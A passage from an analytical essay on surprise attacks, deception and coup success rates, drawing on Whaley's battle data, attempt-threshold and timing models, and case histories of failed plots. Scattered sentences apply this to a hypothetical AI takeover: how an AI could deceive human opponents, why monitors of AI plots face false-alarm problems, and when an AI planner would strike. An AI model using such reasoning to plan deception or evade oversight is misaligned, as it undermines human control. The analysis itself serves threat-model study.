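A more serious worry is that Whaley knew how each battle ended when he coded it. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he lists lopsided casualties and results far from what commanders expected as clues that surprise or deception had occurred. He treated these clues only as a reason to look for evidence. But if he searched harder for surprise in one-sided victories, he would have found more of it there, even if surprise made no difference to the outcome.

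Armies that are good at surprise may also be better in other ways. Whaley concedes that his figures can't prove cause, because generals who think of deceiving the enemy might be the type who win anyway. He had no measure of how well each side planned or fought. The true effect of surprise is probably smaller than the table suggests, although bias would have to be very large to produce a gap of 50 percentage points by itself.

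### Surprise against numbers

Larger forces do not explain why surprise attackers had a much better record in battles after the First World War. They had on average 1.2 times the defender's strength, compared with 1.1 times for attackers without surprise. In the First World War, surprise attackers did have a larger advantage, 2.5 to 1 compared with about 1.8 to 1.

Whaley measured strength near the point of attack, so the ratios already include part of what deception achieves. Allied deception kept 19 German divisions at the Pas-de-Calais before the Normandy landings in June 1944 and for 66 days afterwards, waiting for an invasion there that never came. Only three weakened German divisions were in Normandy to meet the eight Allied divisions that arrived on the first day. Whaley estimated that the whole deception occupied about 2,000 people, most of them part-time.

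The American military historian Trevor Dupuy, who built numerical models of combat from past battles, made the strongest general claim. In 1987 he called surprise "the greatest of all combat multipliers", a judgement Woodford quotes in *Dupuy's Verities*. In Dupuy's account, surprise makes the attacker more mobile and less vulnerable, and the defender more vulnerable. In 2004 his institute studied the question again for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. It found that surprise helped more than better information about the battlefield did, and that the main benefit of better information was preventing surprise by the enemy. Woodford calls these results tentative and says that nobody has funded a follow-up.

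Officers also cite a larger figure. A reader of Woodford's post quotes the British writer Jim Storr as saying that surprise has more effect than a ten-to-one advantage in numbers. The reader thinks the figure comes from a 1993 British defence memorandum, but had not seen the memorandum.

Whaley's data don't support anything so large. Among attackers who did about as well as they intended, those without surprise had roughly 1.3 times the numerical advantage of those with it, both in the First World War and afterwards. This comparison is crude because it covers only successful attackers. Very few commanders attack when the enemy outnumbers them ten to one, so the list can't show what would happen if they did. It does show that some attacks fail despite surprise. At Tanga in East Africa in 1914, the British had surprise and an overwhelming advantage in numbers and still lost. Whaley also counts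 the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961 as a surprise attack, and Cuban forces defeated it within three days.

Surprise often lets an attacker of roughly equal strength win, but there is little evidence that it lets a very weak one win. An AI with few physical forces of its own would resemble the invaders at the Bay of Pigs more than the Allies in Normandy.

### How attackers mislead

Whaley's theory of deception starts from the number of places an attacker could plausibly strike. A defender who sees one possible target will guard it. With two equally likely targets, the defender has an even chance of guarding the wrong one, and with four the chance is three in four. Adding a second target helps the attacker most, because each further one raises that chance by less and takes about as much effort to fake.

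The data roughly fit this. Defenders misjudged the place of attack, at least to some degree, in 53 percent of operations where the attacker threatened one place, 73 percent where it threatened two, 85 percent where it threatened three or four, and all seven where it threatened five or more. These rates are higher than random guessing would produce, partly because defenders often misread even a single threat.

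Deception works better when it convinces the enemy of one wrong answer than when it leaves them unsure. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet 1985), a thesis that reanalyses Whaley's cases, explains why with a duel. Blue and Red must each see the other before firing, and the first accurate shot wins. If Blue sets up a dummy that looks more real than Blue does, Red fires at the dummy and loses. If the dummy looks exactly like Blue, Red has an even chance of firing at the right target. Red could come closer to tell them apart, but that would give Blue time to shoot first.

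Whaley found deception in 84 percent of the strategic operations on his list, but he included only operations that involved surprise or deception, so the figure doesn't show how common deception is in war. In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80 percent. Deception is therefore less likely to be a routine part of victory, but this doesn't contradict Whaley's finding that it helps those who use it. In his data, the trimmed casualty ratio was 6.3 to 1 for surprise with deception and 2.0 to 1 for surprise without it.

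Whaley found that skilled deceivers were easy to deceive. The British ran the most elaborate deceptions of the Second World War, yet they kept some 25 divisions at home to meet a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had dropped the plan. Whaley concludes that an attacker who tries deception almost always succeeds, even against a victim practised in it. If so, an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than its human opponents to mislead them.

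### Warnings that nobody acts on

Surprise rarely depends on perfect secrecy. Whaley found that the victim had received some reasonably specific warning in every case he studied. According to a CIA review of his work, he could attribute the surprise to the attacker's security precautions in only four of 61 strategic cases and at most seven of 54 tactical ones. In late May 1941, an informant told Louis Lochner, the Associated Press bureau chief in Berlin, that Germany would invade the Soviet Union at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, which was the day the invasion began.

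In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that such warnings usually fail because leaders don't act on them in time. The warnings are ambiguous and mixed with reassuring signs, and leaders fit them into their existing theories about what the enemy wants. Mobilising an army is also expensive, may provoke the war it is meant to prevent, and makes leaders look foolish if nothing happens. Each day's delay seems reasonable, but the attacker only needs the defender to wait too long once.

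An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to decide whether to act on a warning. Suppose signs of an attack appear on 90 percent of the days just before a real one and on 5 percent of ordinary days. If an attack comes once in 1,000 days, those days will produce about 50 false alarms and probably one real one. An official who ignores every alarm will therefore be right about 98 percent of the time, but will be unprepared for the attack. People who monitor AI systems for signs of a plot would face the same difficulty if real plots were rare.

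False alarms also make the people who raise them less credible. Of 102 surprise attacks for which Whaley had data, 17 came after at least one earlier false alert, compared with three of 61 attacks without surprise. In at least five of the 17, the earlier alert was accurate when the informant sent it, but the attacker then postponed. Of all the operations, 44 percent started later than planned. Colonel Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer, passed on correct dates for Hitler's attack in the west and lost credibility each time Hitler changed them.

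Even obtaining the attacker's plans may not help the defender. Whaley knew of ten cases in which the defender obtained detailed documents about the coming attack. In five, the documents were fakes planted by the attacker, and the defender believed them every time. In the other five, the documents were genuine, and the defender dismissed them in four.

### Surprise, victory and the political aim

Whaley's table records whether each attack achieved surprise and whether it met the commander's aims in that battle. It does not record whether the attacker's government got what it went to war for. Five famous attacks, all of which achieved surprise, show how much the results of the battle and the war can differ.

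| Attack | First result | Political aim |
|---|---|---|
| Germany on the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Vast advances and mass surrenders | Failed, and Germany lost the war |
| Japan on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Eight US battleships sunk or damaged | Failed, and Japan lost the war |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, October 1973 | Early gains, which Israel largely reversed within three weeks | Egypt later regained Sinai, but Syria did not regain the Golan Heights |
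| Hamas on Israel, October 2023 | Attackers overran bases and villages | Disputed, at an enormous cost to Gaza |
| Ukraine on Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | At least ten aircraft destroyed, by US estimates | The strike did not end Russia's air campaign |

Germany broke its treaty with the Soviet Union by launching a surprise attack with about three million men. Stalin had received many warnings, but he feared provoking Hitler and doubted that Germany would open a second front while Britain was still fighting. Hitler expected the Soviet state to collapse within months. The Soviets lost whole armies that summer, but they moved factories east, raised new armies and stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December.

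Japan's planners chose a Sunday because, as Whaley notes, it was the one day they could count on the American battleships being in port. The attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans and cost Japan 29 aircraft. But the US aircraft carriers were at sea, and the attackers left the fuel stores and repair yards largely intact. Japan hoped to seize South-East Asia while the American fleet was weak and then negotiate from strength. Instead, the attack united Americans behind a war that they were likely to win because their economy was much larger.

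A surprise attacker with a limited aim can succeed even if the later fighting goes badly, as Egypt did in 1973. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could offset Israel's air force. In the spring, Israel's chief of staff had called up some reservists against the advice of the head of military intelligence, and no attack came, which made the intelligence chief's reassurances in October more convincing. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October. By the ceasefire, Israeli forces had crossed in the other direction and surrounded an Egyptian army. But President Anwar Sadat had mainly wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, and the war led to negotiations, a peace treaty in 1979 and the return of Sinai by 1982.

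More than a year before the 7 October attack, Israeli officers obtained a Hamas plan for a very similar assault but judged it beyond the group's abilities. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Hamas obtained the release of many Palestinian prisoners and put the Palestinian question back at the centre of world politics, but it did not get the full regional war against Israel that its leaders had hoped for. Israel killed most of those leaders and devastated Gaza, so even people sympathetic to Hamas's aims disagree about whether the attack advanced them.

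On 1 June 2025, a day before peace talks in Istanbul, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. The drones had been hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins. President Volodymyr Zelensky said planning had taken 18 months. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. The attack cost little for the damage it did, but Russia still had enough bombers to continue its missile attacks, and it will be harder to park such trucks near an air base again.

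These attacks are famous partly because of what followed, so they can't yield a success rate. Surprise did decide other conflicts. Germany took Denmark within hours on 9 April 1940, and Israel defeated three neighbours in six days in June 1967. In both cases, the fighting ended before the defender or its allies could bring in reinforcements. By contrast, Germany and Japan attacked much larger opponents that survived the first blow and had years to recover. An AI attempting a takeover would face a similar danger if its first move succeeded but left enough people and equipment outside its control to fight back.

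### States that start wars

Most wars begin without a surprise on this scale, but the side that starts a war chooses when it begins. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), compared how often states won the interstate wars they started since 1816 with how often they won wars started against them.

| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when it was the target |
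|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

Initiators did better in every row, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. These rates count wars won, whether or not the winner got the political result it wanted. Initiators other than democracies won only slightly more often than coups succeed.

Part of the advantage comes from striking first, but much of it probably comes from choosing whom to fight. Reiter and Stam argue that democratic leaders start only wars they are very likely to win, because losing a war can drive them from office. Dictators can more easily survive a failed war, so they accept worse odds. If that is right, the 93 percent reflects how cautious these leaders were as much as how well they fought. US covert operations fit the same reasoning, since officials who lost little by failing kept trying at poor odds.

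### Attacks that never came

Whaley's 69 percent covers only attackers who achieved surprise, so it leaves out attacks the defender detected in time and plans the attacker dropped.

Whaley's list includes Hitler's planned invasion of Britain in 1940 only as a deception, because Hitler never launched it. At Midway in June 1942, the Japanese fleet tried to deceive the Americans, but they had broken enough of its codes to be waiting with an ambush, and Japan lost four aircraft carriers. An attack that the defender discovers in time can end in a worse defeat than an ordinary attack, since the attacker has planned for an enemy who isn't ready.

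Of the 108 operations with surprise, 75 met or exceeded their aims. That count leaves out plans for surprise that the planners called off or that failed because the defender found out. If there were 42 such plans and we count them all as failures, the success rate falls to one half. Whaley covers 16 wars, and staffs draw up many more plans than they carry out, so there could easily have been 42.

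Not every cancelled plan should count as a failure, though. Some planners cancelled because a better opportunity arose, and many lost nothing by waiting. Three of Whaley's strategic operations went ahead only after 16 or more postponements. A surprise works only once, and an attacker who can wait that long launches when the odds look best. The recorded success rate reflects that freedom to choose the timing.

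Histories of surprise attacks also contain few of the warnings that worked, though they contain many that defenders ignored. If a defender mobilises and the attacker then calls off the operation, the warning looks like a false alarm. For example, no one can say with confidence whether Israel's call-up in the spring of 1973 prevented an attack or responded to a threat that did not exist.

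## Models of when planners choose to act

A success rate depends on which attempts planners chose to launch, so it isn't a direct measure of how well they plan. Suppose ten novices and ten experts each plan a coup. Two of the novices have an even chance of succeeding, and the other eight have a 20 percent chance. The experts plan better, so six have an even chance and four have a 20 percent chance. If all 20 went ahead, an average of 2.6 novices and 3.8 experts would succeed.

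If nobody acts on less than an even chance, the novices launch two coups and win one, while the experts launch six and win three. Both groups have a 50 percent success rate, and the experts' skill shows up only in the number of attempts.

### The attempt threshold

A planner compares making an attempt with waiting. Let S be the value of success to the planner, F the value of failure and Q the value of waiting, which includes the chance of a better opening later. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. The planner does at least as well by acting as by waiting when

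pS + (1 − p)F ≥ Q.

Subtracting F from both sides gives p(S − F) ≥ Q − F. Success is worth more than failure, so we can divide by S − F to get the attempt threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the planner would act:

p* = (Q − F) / (S − F).

An officer with a secure post might have S = 100, F = −50 and Q = 25, which gives a threshold of 75/150, or 0.5. If he learns that the president is about to purge him, waiting becomes much worse, say Q = −20, and his threshold drops to 30/150, or 0.2. He will now accept a one-in-five chance of success, even though the plot is no more likely to succeed than before.

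| Planner (invented values) | S | F | Q | Attempt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with a secure post | 100 | −50 | 25 | 50% |
| Officer about to be purged | 100 | −50 | −20 | 20% |
| Plotter who expects arrest tomorrow | 100 | −50 | −50 | 0% |
| Official whose career would survive a failure | 100 | 15 | 25 | 12% |
| Leader whom a failure would ruin | 100 | −500 | 25 | 88% |

The official resembles the Americans who kept backing armed dissidents abroad, and the leader in the last row resembles the cautious elected leaders in Reiter and Stam's data.

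The threshold p* depends only on the gaps between the three values. Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives (Q − F)/(S − Q), the planner's possible loss from acting divided by the possible gain. The officer with a secure post could lose 75 or gain 75, so he needs an even chance of success. The officer about to be purged could lose only 30 and could gain 120, so he needs a one-in-five chance.

### What selection does to the record

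The success rate of launched attempts is usually higher than the threshold, the lowest chance of success at which planners will act. Suppose 100 planners have chances of success spread evenly from zero to 100 percent. If their threshold is 50 percent, half act, and they win 75 percent of the time on average. If a wave of purges lowers everyone's threshold to 20 percent, 80 act and win 60 percent of the time on average. The success rate falls, but the number of successful coups rises from about 38 to 48.

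Selection can also hide the effect of a good defence. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and the ruler creates a presidential guard that lowers every planner's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Now only 30 planners act, and they win 65 percent of the time. The guard almost halves the number of successful coups, from about 38 to about 20. But a researcher who studied only launched coups would see the success rate fall by ten points and conclude that guards help only a little.

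If planners judge their odds correctly, none of them acts below their threshold, the lowest odds they would accept, so the success rate can't be lower than the average threshold. The two are equal only if every planner acts as soon as the odds reach their threshold, for example because the odds improve slowly and the planner doesn't wait. A success rate of about one half therefore suggests that the average coup plotter would have accepted even odds or worse.

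### Capozza's model of coups

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, treats it as normal for a small core of plotters to act as soon as its prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups then reflects the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, not the strength of governments. On this account, the rate is near one half because plotters have about as much to lose as to gain. Stronger governments give plotters fewer good openings, so attempts have become much rarer, but the success rate has barely changed because plotters still wait for an opening that is good enough.

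The rest of the model explains who joins. Capozza, like Singh, treats a coup as a coordination problem among members of the elite. A participant's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power. Extra people add nothing by themselves, so Capozza does not treat a mass mob as a small coup.

The winners purge the losers. In many collective efforts, people prefer to let others take the risk and share the benefits later, but an officer who expects a purge can't safely wait, because he may end up on the losing side. Capozza concludes that undecided officers move early to protect themselves.

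A reputation for savagery can help plotters because it makes officers more afraid to oppose them. But purges also harm whoever carries them out, and officers won't want to join a junta they fear too much. At the extreme, the state is no longer worth taking and nobody attempts a coup.

Capozza also distinguishes selective terror, which protects regimes, from indiscriminate terror, which topples them. The attempt threshold helps explain the difference. If the ruler punishes only plotters, and more harshly than before, F might fall from −50 to −100, which would raise the secure officer's threshold from 50 to about 63 percent. If the ruler also punishes loyal officers at random, waiting becomes dangerous too. Lowering Q to −20 and leaving F at −50 would reduce the threshold to 20 percent.

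The stable success rate fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Punishments for failed plotters have ranged from execution to none, and the prize has ranged from a poor country's treasury to an oil state. The theory does not require risk and reward to balance in the average coup for 70 years. Venezuela's 13 straight failures are also hard to explain. Even if each plot had a 20 percent chance of success, such a run would happen only about once in 18 tries. Luck may account for some of this, since Venezuela is the most extreme case on a long list. To the extent that luck does not explain the run, its plotters either accepted very poor odds or kept misjudging them.

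### Do the least-armed plotters do best?

Capozza claims that the success rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. This is true at the top of an army, where officers in the ruling circle succeed far more often than those outside it, even though a defence minister commands no battalion himself and a colonel directly controls soldiers and vehicles. It is not true lower down, where sergeants and junior officers have less firepower than colonels and the worst record of all. The pattern fits better if success depends mainly on command and closeness to power, which the model also allows.

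Insiders succeed 76 percent of the time and outsiders 29 percent, which is a problem for any model with a single threshold for acting. If all plotters needed an even chance of success and moved as soon as they had one, both groups would succeed half the time, and the insiders' advantages would only let them act more often. So either the two groups' thresholds differ or many plotters don't act at the first acceptable moment.

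Planners could plausibly have different thresholds. With S = 100 and F = −50, a threshold of 76 percent requires Q to be about 65, and a threshold of 29 percent requires Q to be about −6. A defence minister already has much of what a successful coup would bring him, so he can wait for excellent odds. A captain has much less to give up. Some of the 47-point gap could therefore come from outsiders' willingness to accept worse odds.

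Insiders probably have better odds as well. Only a few dozen people in any country belong to the ruling circle, but they led 40 percent of the attempts. Although they have more reason to wait, they must get acceptable opportunities far more often than other officers do.

### Qi's two equations

A statistical model can account for selection by jointly estimating who attempts a coup and who succeeds. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi 2024) does this with Powell and Thyne's 491 attempts. Qi sets the value of waiting in the earlier condition to zero, so plotters act if pB > (1 − p)C, where B is the benefit of success and C the loss from failure. Since nobody can measure B and C, Qi treats them as roughly equal, which gives a threshold of 50 percent.

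The observed rate of 49.9 percent doesn't test the idea well, even though it looks like a close match. If every plotter required at least an even chance and judged the odds correctly, the average would be above 50 percent, because some would have much better odds than they needed. Qi accepts that some plotters may have been irrational and others may have been trying to save themselves.

Qi's selection equation gives each country a hidden score for each year. The score depends on the type of government, economic conditions, political violence, the number of previous coups, and an error term for everything the data don't capture. A coup attempt occurs if the score is above zero. For years with an attempt, the outcome equation gives a second score, which determines whether the attempt succeeds. Qi estimates both equations together and allows their error terms to be correlated. A positive correlation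 would mean that unrecorded circumstances that lead to coup attempts, such as a quarrel between the president and his generals, also help the attempts succeed.

The types of government differ greatly in how often they face coups and very little in how often those coups succeed.

| Type of government | Attempts, 1950–2023 | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 110 | 17.2 | 48.2% |
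| Personalist (one dominant leader) | 113 | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant-party | 82 | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 25 | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 122 | 2.3 | 51.6% |

Military regimes faced attempts more than seven times as often as democories. But if all five regime types had the same true success rate, chance would produce gaps like those in the last column more than half the time. This is the best evidence in Qi's paper that plotters wait until the odds are tolerable. If they acted without regard to the odds, it would be a strange coincidence for a democracy and a junta to be equally easy to overthrow.

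The two-equation model adds less than the table does. The estimated correlation between the error terms is 0.709, with a p-value of 0.445, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Qi says selection bias may be weaker than expected. In the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Qi states more firmly that the expected chance of success significantly affects attempts. Most factors in the outcome equation have no significant effect, which Qi reads as a sign that selection matters more than the factors do. We would also see this if there were too few attempts to detect their effects.

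Qi separates the two equations by assuming that the number of previous coups affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether it succeeds. That is doubtful, because Singh found that a coup's outcome is related to the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. Officers who have seen several coups succeed may expect the next one to succeed too, and their expectations help determine whether it does.

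### A rival explanation for the stable rate

The success rate could also stay constant without plotters waiting for good odds. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a coordination model to Cline Center data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. The model is a global game, in which each player has slightly different private information about the government's strength. If everyone knew its exact strength, there could be two stable outcomes, one where everybody joins the coup and one where nobody does. When people's information differs slightly, only one stable outcome remains, in which each person joins if the government looks weaker than a cutoff.

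A participant gains b if the coup succeeds, loses k if it fails, and gets nothing by staying out. The person at the cutoff is indifferent between joining and staying out, so the chance of success at that point is 1/(1 + b/k). This is again the attempt threshold, with S = b, F = −k and Q = 0. If the gain from success is three times the loss from failure, people will join when the chance of success is more than one in four.

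In the coordination model, a bigger prize makes a coup more likely to succeed because more people join, whereas a lone planner offered more will accept worse odds and so fail more often. When private information is almost exact and k = 1, a coup succeeds if it needs no more than b/(1 + b) of the potential participants, which is half of them when b = 1 and three-quarters when b = 3.

Baker and colleagues assume that an attempt occurs whenever the average benefit of a successful coup is positive, so the government's strength affects only whether the attempt succeeds. In Capozza's model, a weaker government leads to more attempts but doesn't change the success rate. In one simulation, Baker and colleagues made every country more democratic, which their estimates link to a smaller benefit from coups. The number of coups fell by 7 percent, and the success rate stayed at about 44 percent. Both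 models can therefore produce rarer coups with similar odds of success, so we can't tell from the long-run trend which one is right.

The assumption about attempts is hard to believe, because it implies that plotters ignore how well defended the president is when they decide whether to act. Because of this assumption, the model treats slow economic growth, which predicts more attempts, as raising the benefits of a coup. Slow growth might instead lead to attempts by weakening the government.

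Baker and colleagues almost certainly also count plots that never became attempts as failed coups. To measure how accurate people's information is, they treat 198 coups labelled as conspiratorial as weak attacks, with less than 10 percent participation, and none of the 198 succeeded. The Cline Center's 2023 edition lists 205 conspiracies, and its success rate with conspiracies included matches the paper's overall rate of 45 percent. Without the 198, the paper's rate would be 59 percent.

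### When to use a surprise that works once

In the attempt threshold, Q is given. The political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out how valuable it is to wait. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) considers resources such as double agents, broken codes and new weapons, which the owner can usually exploit only by risking their discovery. Britain had this problem with the German codes it had broken. One historian claimed that the British left Coventry undefended against an air raid to protect the secret, though others dispute this.

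Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die. Each roll sets the stakes, and the player either uses the resource or pays to wait for another roll. A player who uses it whatever the roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for at least a three earns the most, $8.25, while waiting for a six loses $3 because the wait costs more than the six is worth. The best policy is to act whenever the stakes reach a set threshold.

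Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extend the model to secret flaws in an opponent's software. Let s be the current stakes and V the value of having the resource available. Let u be the chance that the resource survives being used, which they call stealth, and r the chance that it survives a year unused, which they call persistence. A payoff next year is worth only a fraction w of the same payoff today. Using the resource now brings s + wuV, and waiting brings wrV. So the owner should use it when

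s ≥ w(r − u)V.

V is the average value of following the best policy, so it also depends on the threshold. With stakes from one to six, w = 0.9, r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, V is 5.77. The right-hand side is about 2.1, so the owner should act when the stakes are three or higher.

For a resource that works only once, u = 0 and the condition becomes s ≥ wrV. With w still at 0.9, the owner should wait for at least a five if the resource never decays, and at least a three if it has an 80 percent chance of lasting another year. If the chance is only 30 percent, the owner should use it at once, whatever the stakes. The owner should hold out for a higher roll when very large stakes are possible but rare. For example, if the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with an 80 percent chance of keeping the resource should wait for at least a five instead of a three.

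For a coup plotter, the value of success is about the same every year, but the chance of success changes. We can replace s with pS + (1 − p)F, the average value of an attempt. The condition is then the attempt threshold again, with Q equal to wrV. Q is lower still for a plotter, who goes to prison if discovered, whereas a discovered double agent only stops being useful. A plot with many members is likely to leak, so its leaders should accept worse odds than two people who can keep a secret for years.

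The model implies that an opponent's good behaviour when little is at stake is poor evidence of how it will behave when a lot is, because an opponent who has looked predictable may have been saving a surprise. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting opponents just when the stakes become large. For treaties, he suggests dividing implementation into stages with similar stakes, so that neither side ever has an especially good moment to cheat.

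Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with known cyberattacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four undiscovered software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed. It also avoided detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use for such a weapon, and the attackers did use it early. The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 computers, but the company noticed quickly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev explain Iran's haste by saying that it must have felt a great need to show it was not passive.

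These cases are consistent with the model but can't test it, because nobody measured the stakes independently. If an attacker moves early with a poorly hidden weapon, we can always say the stakes must have seemed high.

### Misjudgement, panic and the fear of moving second

All these models assume that planners know their odds, at least roughly. If their estimates contain errors, the people who act will tend to be the ones who overestimated. Suppose ten plotters each have a 40 percent chance of success, but five think it is 55 percent and five think it is 25 percent. If plotters act only when they think their chance is at least 50 percent, the five optimists act and win two coups on average. An observed success rate can therefore be lower than the threshold, and a rate near one half doesn't prove that plotters would settle for an even chance.

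This is one way foresight affects the success rate. A planner who estimated the odds correctly would have made no attempt in this example. Among planners with the same threshold, those who judge their chances better should have fewer failures, because they skip attempts that look promising but would probably fail. If human plotters are often overconfident, an AI with the judgement of the best humans might make fewer attempts than those plotters and succeed in a larger share of them.

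Panic has the opposite effect. A plotter who believes the police are on the way may act without estimating his chances. From outside, this looks the same as a rational decision to act on terrible odds, as in the third row of the threshold table, where the plotter will act on any chance at all because he expects to be punished either way. The coup lists record dates and outcomes but not what the plotters expected to happen if they waited, so we can't remove these cases from the average.

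Some plotters clearly did act to protect themselves. Qi's example is Idi Amin, who overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) looks at the same problem from the ruler's side. Purging strong rivals makes a dictator safer in the long run, but it may provoke them into launching a coup immediately. A sensible ruler would therefore purge them when they are least able to respond. If rulers do this, many coups by officers who fear a purge will have poor odds, because the ruler chose the timing.

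Two groups can also provoke each other. Schelling (1958) asks in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational players could become more likely to attack just because each fears what the other fears. The attempt threshold shows how they might. Suppose two army factions each have S = 100, F = −50 and, as long as the other stays quiet, Q = 25, and that being struck first is as bad as failing. If one faction puts the probability that the other will strike first at r, waiting is worth 25(1 − r) − 50r, or 25 − 75r. Its threshold is then 0.5(1 − r), which falls as r rises.

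If each faction has a 45 percent chance of winning by moving first, both stay quiet when r, the risk that the other attacks, is zero. Once one of them thinks r is above 10 percent, its threshold for attacking drops below 45 percent and it prefers to attack. The other faction can work this out, so it has reason to raise its own estimate of r and may attack first. This can happen even though neither has become stronger or more ambitious and both would have preferred that neither attack.

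## Case histories of failed plots, second attempts and small conquering forces

Unlike the planners in the models, who act on a probability, real plotters act on assumptions, for example that a bomb will kill its target or that a legislature will be unable to meet. Case histories can show which assumption failed and whether a better planner would have noticed the problem beforehand.

### Four failures

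| Attempt | Main assumption | Main cause of failure | Would better foresight have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, July 1944 | The bomb would kill Hitler | Chance, then slow coordination | Probably not |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Everyone would accept orders from the top | Unforeseen reaction | Quite possibly |
| Turkey, July 2016 | The president would be in custody before the country woke up | Exposure, and too few troops | Probably not |
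| South Korea, December 2024 | Soldiers could stop the legislature from voting | Unforeseen reaction and poor coordination | Yes, perhaps by preventing the attempt |

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 used Operation Valkyrie, an army plan for restoring order if bombing or a revolt by forced labourers caused a breakdown. They altered it so that its orders would send the Reserve Army to occupy German cities, disarm the SS and arrest the Nazi leaders. Most of the soldiers carrying out the coup would believe they were defending the government.

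The German coup attempt of 20 July 1944 depended on killing Hitler. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg took two blocks of explosive to a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, but someone interrupted him while he was setting the fuses, and he armed only one. Another officer then moved the briefcase holding the bomb behind a thick table support. The explosion killed four people and left Hitler with minor injuries. Stauffenberg had to fly to Berlin at once, because he was both the assassin and an organiser of the coup. His colleagues there waited about three hours for definite news before sending out the main orders.

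Two blocks of explosive would probably have killed everyone in the room, so Hitler survived mostly by luck. A better planner might have moved faster in Berlin or prepared for Hitler's survival, but the plotters themselves thought the coup was hopeless if he lived. Stauffenberg both planted the bomb and helped lead the coup in Berlin because very few of the conspirators could get near Hitler, and better planning could not have changed that.

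The group had also failed before. In March 1943, Henning von Tresckow's bomb on Hitler's plane didn't explode. Eight days later, Rudolf von Gersdorff planned to blow himself up beside Hitler at an exhibition, but Hitler left early. Nobody discovered either attempt, so the conspirators could try again, but they had no further chance once a bomb had gone off.

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had no such trouble with access, because they included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They wanted to stop Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would pass much of the central government's power to the republics. They expected him to approve a state of emergency or stay out of the way, and they expected the public to stay passive, as it had when party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

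Gorbachev refused. KGB special forces were near Yeltsin's country house on the first morning, but nobody ordered them to arrest him, and he drove to the parliament and organised the resistance. The plotters left many telephone lines working. At a televised press conference, the hands of the man they had named acting president shook.

The plotters had enough soldiers but misjudged how other people would react. Of the four groups, they could have gained the most from better foresight, since they could have arrested Yeltsin before announcing anything. They held back partly because they wanted the takeover to look lawful, and an arrest might have provoked resistance elsewhere. Even if they had won, they would have inherited a nearly bankrupt state whose republics were leaving, so the coup might have passed the seven-day test and still collapsed within months.

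In Turkey, the plotters reportedly meant to begin at about 3 a.m. on 16 July 2016 and to seize President Erdoğan at the hotel where he was on holiday. On the afternoon of the 15th, an army major warned the intelligence service. The general staff closed the airspace to military flights, and the plotters started that evening instead. Starting early was reasonable, because a plotter who expects arrest tomorrow has reason to act even if the chance of success is very small. But it meant that tanks were on the streets while people were still awake and watching television.

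In Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the chief of the general staff refused to endorse it even though the plotters held him at gunpoint. Erdoğan had left his hotel before the commandos arrived, and huge crowds answered his call to take to the streets. The general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers had taken part, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces.

A planner can foresee that one of several thousand people may talk without knowing which one. Starting at 3 a.m. might have helped, but most senior commanders would still have opposed the coup. Some of these details are uncertain because they come from Turkish prosecutions. The government blames followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied any involvement.

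South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, began with much more authority than the Turkish plotters. He declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, claiming he was protecting the country from "anti-state" forces. Business Standard's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon appeals life sentence for martial law decree* reports that a court found he had used troops and police to try to seize the legislature, arrest his opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time". The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of legislators demands it, so he had to stop them from voting.

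Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police, and 190 of the 300 voted to repeal Yoon's martial law decree, including 18 from his own party (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Yoon lifted the decree after about six hours.

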